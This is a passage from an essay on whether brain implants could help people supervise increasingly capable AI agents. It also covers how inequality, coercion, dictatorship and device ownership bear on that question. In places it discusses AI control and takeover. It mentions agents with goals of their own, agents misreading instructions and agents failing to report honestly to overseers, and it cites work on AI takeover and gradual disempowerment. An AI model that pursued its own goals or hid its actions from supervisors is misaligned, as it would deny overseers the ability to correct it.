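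METR estimates the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several estimates from 2026 give a doubling time of about four months. Anything that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(36/*T*) over three years.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
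|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons, original series | 7 years | 1.35 times |
| Recorded neurons, Stevenson's re-analysis | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| METR's time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | About 35 times |
| METR's time horizon, 2026 readings | 4 months | 512 times |

The table compares a measure of equipment, the number of neurons recorded, with a measure of performance, the time horizon, so it doesn't show that people will fall behind by a factor of several hundred. Recording twice as many neurons doesn't give a person twice the ability, and might add nothing if the new electrodes picked up much the same information as the old ones. The neuron counts also come from the best laboratory experiments, many of them on animals, so we can infer little from them about what a person could have implanted.

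An AI with a 16-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, so it may be useless for running a water supply. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a 16-hour horizon grew 512-fold, it would reach about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of a person's work. Nobody has tested AI on tasks of that length, so the figure is only an extrapolation of the trend.

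No data series tracks how well people supervise AI, with and without an implant, as the AI improves, so a proper comparison isn't possible. The two trends are still evidence against interfaces catching up by themselves, because AI is improving quickly at whole tasks while neurotechnology is improving slowly at one of the things an implant would need.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that augmented people have no hope of keeping up with AI. The website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. A part-mechanical horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but engineers would build the car much earlier, even if work on the horse had started 20 years before the first mass-market car. The horse's builders have to fit their machinery to a living animal, while car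 designers can start from scratch.

The website makes the same point about implants. To work better than a screen, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to what its user already believes and can do, and scientists don't know how the brain stores beliefs and skills. And if an implant let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million computers ten thousand times faster.

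Zheng and Meister expect something similar on the roads. They write that once the last human driver retires, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second. They compare people on those roads to snails on a motorway and say people should keep off them.

The cyborg horse analogy is a good argument against trying to match AI's speed and ability, but it is less convincing about control. Cars soon became faster than people, but drivers still decided where to go and when to stop. Unlike cars, however, AI agents may have goals of their own.

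AI could speed up neurotechnology, but clinical trials would limit the gain. For the number of recorded neurons to double every four months instead of every seven years, progress would have to be 21 times as fast. AI might achieve this in designing electrodes or training decoders, but it can't compress two years of observing patients into a month. If a new implant needs five years of laboratory work and five years of trials, making the laboratory work ten times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 5.5. The same AI could also speed up AI research, which doesn't require waiting for patients to heal.

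Pugnet's plan to merge with AI depends much more on neurotechnology speeding up than Yudkowsky and Soares's plan does, because he doesn't assume that anyone will stop the AI.

### Directing without matching speed

Control may depend more on good judgement about goals than on speed. Jiang gives the example of a skilled Rubik's cube solver, who makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn. Her muscles, spinal cord and sense of touch, along with the cube's mechanism, handle the rest. A slow stream of decisions can therefore direct fast, complicated behaviour. Language works similarly, because a few words can convey a lot to someone who shares the speaker's background knowledge. If the engineer told her agents to protect the hospital's supply first, that one sentence could govern thousands of their actions.

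However, the solver's hands have no goals of their own, and she can feel a wrong turn at once. The engineer may not find out for months that her agents interpreted "protect" differently from how she meant it. She would need agents that do what she means, bring her important decisions and wait for her answer. When they can't wait, such as when a main bursts, she would have to set limits in advance.

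Kitamura's argument that the brain's own capacity limits decisions made through an interface applies here too. In his model, a person's consent is valid only if her own brain handles the steps that determine it, so better devices can't raise the limit on what she can consent to. He assumes that AI, by contrast, will keep growing exponentially. He suggests adding living brain tissue grown from stem cells, although he accepts that this could alter a person's identity.

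The limit on the engineer's capacity matters most if she has to consent to each action separately. If she can validly approve a policy that covers a thousand actions, she can authorize far more with the same capacity. But a policy won't cover every case, and somebody has to notice the ones it doesn't fit.

### How soon augmentation would have to arrive

By niplav's calculation, an implant that makes a person *k* times as good at supervising AI makes up for log₂ *k* doublings. If supervision becomes twice as hard every *T* years, such an implant restores today's balance only if it arrives within

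*T* × log₂ *k* years

After that, the person is worse off with the implant than she is now without it.

| Supervision becomes twice as hard every | Deadline for a twofold improvement | Deadline for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 23 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 10 years |

If supervising AI gets harder as fast as METR's time horizon grew on the 2026 readings, implants will arrive far too late to help. No device has yet made a healthy person better at supervising anything, and Neuralink is unlikely to get approval for people with ALS before 2030. People would have to rely on software, colleagues and limits on what agents may do. If AI took over more of its own development and improved even faster, they would also have less time to put those in place.

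If progress slowed until the difficulty doubled only every three years, a tenfold improvement could come as late as 2036 and still restore the balance. That is possible but optimistic, because a tenfold improvement is far more than any evidence supports and Merge Labs is planning on a timescale of decades. A twofold improvement, which is easier to imagine, would have to arrive by the end of 2029.

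Halting the development of more powerful AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would give researchers more time to develop augmentation. A two-year pause would barely cover one trial, but 20 years could be enough to find out whether implants help healthy people, follow the first volunteers for a decade and train those who benefited. Augmented people might still never match a superintelligence, but they would have time to work on how to build one safely.

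All these deadlines assume that supervision gets harder as fast as AI improves. If control mainly requires good judgement about goals, the difficulty might grow much more slowly, because deciding what a city wants from its water supply doesn't become twice as hard when the agents become twice as capable. A modest improvement in the engineer's judgement could then be useful for many years, however fast AI developed. She might get that improvement without an implant, from training, more time or colleagues who disagree with her. But her judgement can only help with choices she knows about, so the agents would have to report honestly on what they were doing.

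## Inequality and democratic control when some people are augmented

An implant that slightly improved the water-company engineer's judgement might be useful for years, but few people could get one at first. It would help her supervise her agents, and it might also help her win a promotion over a colleague without one. The city's residents would then depend on someone whose decisions they were less able to question.

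### Would the advantage last?

In 2004 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama warned that enhancement might destroy equality before anything else. In his view, people accept equal rights because they believe all humans share an essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. He asked what rights people would claim if they made themselves superior, and what rights everyone else would keep. This worry would apply even if nobody lost money or work.

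In 1993, one of Vinge's reviewers warned of a sinister elite. Later writers have focused on advantages that compound. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) imagine wealthy people buying implants, earning more with them and spending the money on better ones. Society might eventually split into two groups whose abilities grow further apart. *When “I” becomes “We”* raises a similar concern about students who link their brains to learn faster, because very few people could afford the first devices.

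The philosopher Allen Buchanan is more hopeful. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argues that many earlier enhancements benefited people who didn't have them, so critics are wrong to treat enhancement as a private luxury. Someone who can't read still gains from medicines that literate people developed. Literacy and computers also became more useful as more people had them, so governments had good reason to pay for schools. Buchanan expects governments to help spread any enhancement that makes people much more productive.

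Gordon and Seth reply that this doesn't always happen. Mobile phones spread almost everywhere, but many people still have no laptop. The first users might also get so far ahead that later access wouldn't close the gap. Augmented workers would earn 22 per cent more after ten years if their pay grew by 2 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. If everyone else then got the same device and all pay grew at the same rate, the gap would remain. It would close only if latecomers' pay grew faster, which could happen if they got a better device while the first users still had old electrodes and scarred tissue.

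Buchanan himself has described a less obvious danger. Every society organises work around abilities it expects most people to have, which he calls the dominant cooperative scheme. Being unable to read is a serious handicap in a modern city, though it was a minor one in a farming village. If water companies redesigned supervision for people who could follow 20 agents at once, an engineer who could follow only five might become unemployable even though her skills hadn't declined.

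### Gains that cancel out

Some advantages are positional, meaning they are valuable only because other people lack them. For example, if everyone at a concert stands up, nobody sees better. Other advantages are shared, such as a more reliable water supply. An implant could bring both kinds, and people would have reason to get one even if it brought only positional advantages.

Suppose two engineers want the same promotion, which is worth 10 units to either of them. The price, pain and risk of an implant add up to a loss of 3 units for its user. If only one of them has an implant, she gets the promotion. Otherwise, each has an even chance. Each implant also improves the water supply by an amount worth *s* to each of them.

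| Who has an implant | Result for an engineer with one | Result for an engineer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 5 |
| One of them | 7 + *s* | *s* |
| Both | 2 + 2*s* | – |

Each engineer gains 2 + *s* by getting an implant, whatever her rival does, so both get one. If *s* is zero, each ends up with 2 instead of 5. They are better off than without implants only if *s* is greater than 1.5. Rapid adoption would therefore be poor evidence that implants were doing any good.

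If augmentation is meant to keep AI under control, most of its benefits should be shared. When an augmented engineer catches a faulty plan, the whole city avoids a burst water main. But her sharper attention would also help her outbid a neighbouring city for a scarce pump, and a company paying for her implant might care more about getting the pump than about catching faulty plans.

### Pressure at work and in the armed forces

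People may have to adopt a device to keep their careers, even if nobody orders them to. Gordon and Seth suggest that people might have to change how they think to suit an implant, to avoid falling behind economically. An employer could also penalize people who refuse a device without formally requiring it. The US Air Force has given pilots amphetamines to keep them alert on long missions. In the early 2000s, its consent form said that taking them was voluntary, but that a commander could declare pilots unfit for the mission if they refused.

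Armed forces have a stronger motive than most employers to augment their people, because a slower side may lose a war. In a 2021 joint paper, Britain's Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office argued that national interest, not ethical argument, might ultimately dictate the use of human augmentation. Nita Farahany told WBUR (2024) that China had called the human brain the sixth domain of warfare and was investing heavily in brain-computer interfaces and in ways to disable brains or spy on them. A radio interview is weak evidence of another country's military doctrine, but fear of a rival's programme could be enough to make a country start its own, whether or not the rival's worked. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a literature review, lists the devices' effect on international relations as one of two points it adds to earlier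 research.

Most Americans say they don't want a brain implant to improve their thinking. In a November 2021 survey, published in March 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Seventy-eight per cent would not want a chip themselves, though 77 per cent favoured using chips to help paralysed people move. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. About six in ten expected widespread use to make most people feel pressure to get a chip, and a similar share expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor.

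The survey took place before ChatGPT and before Neuralink's first human operation, so opinion may have changed. The British citizens' jury of 2026 is more recent, but it considered neural data rather than augmentation. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what people would do once their colleagues had implants. In the example of the two engineers, each could prefer a world without implants but still get an implant if the other had one.

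### How many people could have one

Price would not be the only limit on access to implants. The United States has about 270 million adults, so 1 per cent of them is 2.7 million people. Suppose 4,000 neurosurgeons each did 100 extra implant operations a year, or about two a week:

2,700,000 / (4,000 × 100) = 6.75 years

Both inputs are uncertain. Counts of American neurosurgeons range from just under 4,000 with board certification to nearly 6,000 including trainees, and the higher figure would cut the time to 4.5 years. The assumption of 100 operations a year per surgeon seems generous. Surgeons worldwide have implanted deep brain stimulators in slightly more than 200,000 people over several decades, while this plan calls for 400,000 operations a year in one country. The surgeons would also still have to treat patients with tumours and head injuries.

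Implants also wear out. If each lasts ten years, 400,000 operations a year can maintain implants in at most four million people, or 1.5 per cent of adults. Once they reached that number, surgeons would spend all their extra time on replacements.

| Method | Devices a year | Time to reach 1% of adults | Most adults it could keep supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 surgeons, 100 operations each | 400,000 | 6.8 years | 1.5% |
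| 6,000 surgeons, 100 operations each | 600,000 | 4.5 years | 2.2% |
| 4,000 surgeons, 1,000 automated operations each | 4 million | 8 months | 15% |
| A wearable that lasts three years | 20 million | 7 weeks | 22% |

Neuralink's robot already inserts the threads, but surgeons have had to open the skull. At the end of 2025, Musk said the company would move to almost entirely automated surgery in 2026. Automation could save surgeons' time, but hospitals would still need operating theatres, anaesthetists and follow-up appointments. At $50,000 each, 2.7 million implants would cost $135 billion.

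Wearables would avoid the surgical limit. Most estimates of how many watches Apple sells in a year are well above the 20 million in the comparison. Gordon and Seth also expect wearables to spread sooner than implants. But although wearables could reach everyone, they are the devices least likely to help people much, because they can read so little from the brain or write to it.

Even if implants were free, only a small minority of people could get them for years, and somebody would have to choose who. A lottery would be fair but would give most of the implants to people who don't supervise any AI. Giving them to people who run power grids, water systems and AI laboratories would do more to keep humans in control of AI, but it would also give further advantages to people who already have a lot of power.

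### Humans in control, but not the public

Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of people could use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else. Augmentation could produce the same result less visibly. If 50 augmented people supervised a country's most powerful AI systems, humans would control AI, but the country's other 270 million adults might be no more able to question those 50 people than the AI systems themselves.

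niplav thinks that anyone who tried to make people superintelligent would probably succeed with only a small group, if at all. Its members might become "drunk with power" or be unable to cope with what they learned. Yet niplav also suggests that brain-computer interfaces might be most useful for safety if one well-meaning company took a strong lead and supplied them only to organisations working on alignment, not to those making AI more powerful. On this view, the best plan for controlling AI is also one of the least democratic.

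Democracies already give some decisions to small groups of experts, such as judges and central bankers. They can do this safely because the experts must publish their reasons, other experts can challenge them, and elected politicians can replace them or change the rules. Augmented supervisors could work the same way if people without implants could follow their reasons. The city could test this by giving the engineer's written explanation to an outside expert and asking whether the evidence supported her decision. If no outsider could ever tell, the council would be trusting her much as she trusts her agents.

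### The case for augmenting nearly everyone

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose power without a coup or a rebellion by AI. They called this gradual disempowerment and later presented the argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence companies and governments openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does more of this work, both kinds of influence may weaken. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

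David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that this could happen even if every AI did exactly what it was told. The engineer's five agents could obey the company perfectly, and the company could still stop needing engineers.

Supporters of widespread augmentation hope people will keep their power if institutions still need them. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* calls for "human-boosting" AI rather than "human-automating" AI for this reason. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, proposes AI that augments ordinary people in the short term and AI aligned to each user in the long term. Neither proposal requires an implant, but *Labor-Replacing AI Could Lead to Human Disempowerment*, a web page of proposed responses, includes brain-computer interfaces among the tools that could help keep people economically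 useful.

A worker's bargaining power depends on how much she adds, not on how much she and the AI produce together. Suppose AI agents alone produce work worth 100 a day, and the agents with an engineer produce 110. The company has no reason to pay her more than 10. An implant that raises the total to 120 doubles what she can ask for. But if next year's agents produce 130 alone and 132 with her help, she can ask for only 2, even though the total has risen. In many of the experiments on people working with AI, the person and the AI together did worse than the AI alone.

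The bargaining argument also fails if only a few people have implants. Implants might make those few harder to replace and everyone else easier to replace. A general strike would lose much of its force if a few thousand augmented supervisors could keep the water, power and trains running.

Disempowerment may not happen gradually, or at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause or a sudden disaster could change what voters demand before they lose their influence. But a democracy that waits for a disaster may have fewer ways to respond to it, so there is reason to protect people's bargaining power either way.

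### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

Widespread augmentation would be much less attractive if a government controlled the devices. Jack Rafferty made this argument in a forum post, *A new x-risk factor* (2020), and then in a journal article. Rafferty (2021) starts from the reasons dictatorships fall, which include losing wars and losing the loyalty of citizens or the party's inner circle. Nuclear weapons already protect a regime against invasion. Implants that read the brain could expose officials who hide their doubts, and implants that stimulate it could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them from forming. The regime would no longer need violent crackdowns, which often turn people against it.

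George Orwell and the economist Bryan Caplan both suggested that a totalitarian state would be safest if it ruled the whole world, because its subjects would have no freer country to envy. Rafferty thinks implants would make world rule unnecessary. Democracies would still collapse occasionally, as they do now, but the dictatorships that replaced them would never fall, so every country would eventually become a dictatorship.

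A simple model shows how much this depends on permanence. If each democracy has a chance *p* of becoming a dictatorship in a given year, and each dictatorship has a chance *q* of becoming a democracy, the long-run share of democracies is

*q* / (*p* + *q*)

With *p* at 0.5 per cent and *q* at 1 per cent, two thirds of countries are democracies. If *q* falls to zero, the share eventually falls to zero too, as Rafferty argues. But even if implants only cut *q* to 0.1 per cent, the share drops to one sixth, so dictatorships can become the normal form of government without lasting for ever. The model leaves out help from other countries and anything democracies might do to protect themselves.

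Rafferty is less convincing about the technology. He expects implants to detect dissent "without fail", but decoders make many mistakes even with cooperative patients, and nobody knows how to use an implant to make someone loyal to a particular leader. Cruder tools might still be enough to frighten people. A dictator might let the police jail everyone their decoder flagged, even though many of them would be innocent.

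The number of operations would be a bigger obstacle. At the American rate in the first row of the comparison above, implanting every adult would take 675 years, and the earliest implants would have failed long before then. Even the automated version could never keep working implants in more than 15 per cent of adults. A regime could instead implant its generals, guards and senior officials, who are also the people best placed to overthrow it. But whoever controlled the guards' implants would be a new threat to the dictator, and the regime would also have to survive his death.

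The argument for augmenting nearly everyone depends on people controlling their own devices, while Rafferty's argument depends on a government controlling them. Who owns the software largely determines which argument is right.

### Who would own the models, memories and updates

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on and who will be allowed to merge with AI, and expects billionaires to keep ordinary people out. That may be true of the most powerful systems, but companies usually make more money by selling to many customers, and Merge Labs says it wants to reach as many people as possible. A more likely problem is that almost everyone could merge with AI, but on terms set by whoever owns the systems.

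Merge Labs is the clearest case so far, because OpenAI has invested in it and Altman has a role in both companies. OpenAI's announcement did not give the size of its stake, and an investor can profit from a company without controlling it. But if Merge Labs succeeds, OpenAI could own part of the connection to a user's brain as well as the AI it connects to, which would give OpenAI a reason to make the device work best with its own models.

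The engineer might own little of the system beyond the hardware in her head. That hardware would be useless without the decoder, which would have been trained on her brain activity over several years. If the decoder belonged to the supplier, switching to a rival could require months of retraining. Her stored memories might be on the supplier's servers, and the supplier could decide when to retire a version of the AI that she depended on.

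In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though many people had grown attached to the model. After users complained, the company restored it within days for paying customers. OpenAI had the right to retire the model, and people who disliked the change could switch to another chatbot. Someone whose memory or attention depended on a model would be far less free to leave, and its owner could charge her most of what the device added to her pay.

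Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, thinks people are already becoming part of large networks of AI services. She calls such a person a "d-node", short for dynamical node, because the person both supplies information to the system and responds to what comes back. A phone is enough to make someone a d-node, though an implant would make the connection closer. Schneider also warns that AI services from different companies might act together in ways that no company intended. If so, making each company responsible for its own model would leave nobody responsible for what the services do together.

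Schneider contrasts Orwell's fear of an organisation that monopolises truth with H. G. Wells's 1938 plan for a shared store of all human knowledge. Wells wanted complete copies kept in places as far apart as Peru, China and Iceland to protect the store from danger and interruption. A shared memory network could follow his plan, with copies that no single owner could alter or switch off, but a company that sells access to its store has little reason to allow this.

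### Votes and blame when minds are linked

In 2020 the philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen defended the "hivemind society", in which people use technology to bind their minds together and give up some or all of their individuality. They argued that such a society is plausible enough to take seriously and might allow people to flourish. They also thought most people reject the idea too quickly because most people assume individuality must always be valuable.

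A hivemind would cause problems for elections even if its members were happy in it. Suppose a city council has nine members who vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Each has a 27 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote. If three members link their minds and always vote alike, each of the other six has only a 16 per cent chance, even though every member still has one vote.

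Political parties have the same effect, and democracies tolerate them, but a party member can rebel, and voters can see when she does. The council could treat linked members as a party as long as each could disconnect, think alone and vote differently. If they could not, it would be hard to justify counting them as three voters, but counting them as one would take away two people's votes because of devices in their heads and give governments an excuse to disenfranchise opponents.

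Brain-computer interfaces could also weaken the secret ballot, which protects voters partly because they can't prove how they voted. A recording of a voter's intention as she marked her ballot might serve as proof, and an employer or vote buyer could ask for it. Officials might have to require voters to switch their devices off at the polling station.

Responsibility would also be difficult to divide. If three linked engineers and an AI shut off the wrong valve and a hospital loses its water, none of them may know whose idea it was. Courts can already hold a company liable without finding the person at fault, or make several people jointly liable for the whole loss, and either would compensate the hospital. But criminal guilt usually depends on what an individual knew and intended, which the link would obscure.

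An employer might instead blame the engineer for everything. Gordon and Seth discuss the philosopher Michael Sandel's fear that enhancement makes people responsible for more and leaves them fewer excuses. A company could say that an augmented engineer should have caught the agents' mistake, even if the agents had made 10,000 decisions that day. To prevent this, the law could hold her responsible only for decisions she had the time and information to judge, and hold the company that set her workload responsible for the rest.

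### What the proposed remedies would fix

Public provision would remove the price of an implant as a barrier, but it wouldn't end the shortage of surgeons or guarantee equal use. Britain's National Health Service pays for cochlear implants, but researchers have estimated that fewer than one in ten eligible adults have one. Buchanan and two colleagues proposed an international institute to help useful innovations reach poor countries faster, including by overriding patents in some cases. That could lower the price of a proven device.

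If the state supplied everyone with the same device, it could also use its buying power to demand that manufacturers cover removal costs, accept independent audits and provide long-term support. But it would have a way into millions of brains, as Rafferty fears. Gordon and Seth add that equal access could make people more alike if they adapt their thinking to one popular device, and that the rich might still buy custom versions that let them think as they pleased. A public programme would be safer if it paid for devices from several makers and kept the government away from the data.

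Open standards would let the engineer connect her implant to a different AI, take her decoder with her and find someone else to support it if the maker failed. The standards would also reduce the owner's power to raise prices or force updates. They would not help her judge which AI to trust, and a badly secured open connection might make an attack easier. Rafferty also points out that brain-computer interfaces are hard to keep from dictators because they need no rare material like enriched uranium. Publishing their designs would make that even harder.

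Processing data on the user's own device would stop a company from collecting everyone's recordings in one place. This would work best for the decoder, because the most capable AI would still have to run elsewhere for the foreseeable future. An implant is limited to a few tens of milliwatts because more heat would damage the surrounding tissue, while a server for a large AI model can use around ten kilowatts. With the decoder on her own device, the engineer could keep her raw brain signals private and send out only a finished request, but the answer would still come from the company's model. Even a model on her own device could steer her if its makers had trained it to.

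A legal right to refuse an implant would protect people from being ordered to get one. Wisconsin set a precedent in 2006 by banning anyone from requiring another person to have a microchip implanted. But in the example of the two engineers, each has a reason to get an implant even though nobody requires it. A right to refuse would also be weak in the armed forces unless it protected soldiers' pay and promotion, and a government might suspend it in wartime. To be useful to people who already have implants, the right would have to include disconnecting later, with somebody else paying for the operation.

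Limits on employers would deal with the competition more directly. The law could forbid companies to ask about implants or to favour people who have them. If both engineers then had an equal chance of the promotion, an implant wouldn't improve her prospects, and an engineer would benefit from getting one only if *s* was more than 3. When *s* was between 1.5 and 3, two careful engineers might both refuse implants even though they would both be better off if they both had them. A company could get round the law by rewarding results that only augmented people could achieve, and the law couldn't stop a foreign rival from hiring augmented people. A better rule might forbid employers in most jobs to require implants or ask about them, but allow a regulator to approve implants for particular work if a trial had shown a large shared gain.

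Rafferty considers some ways to stop people from being controlled through implants. One is to encourage good wearables that only read brain activity, in the hope that people won't want surgery, though he admits these might make people want implants more. Another is to disable the implants of people under a dictatorship with an electromagnetic pulse, but this would also damage hospitals and switch off stimulators that patients depend on. A physical off switch that the user could always reach would be simpler, although a government determined to control people could leave it out.

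None of these remedies would give the city's residents a way to question an augmented engineer and her agents. *The Intelligence Curse* also calls for more democratic institutions, and the city council could start by hiring its own inspector. The inspector would need access to the agents' original logs, AI tools from a different supplier, and the legal power to halt a repair until the company explained it in terms that an engineer without an implant could check.
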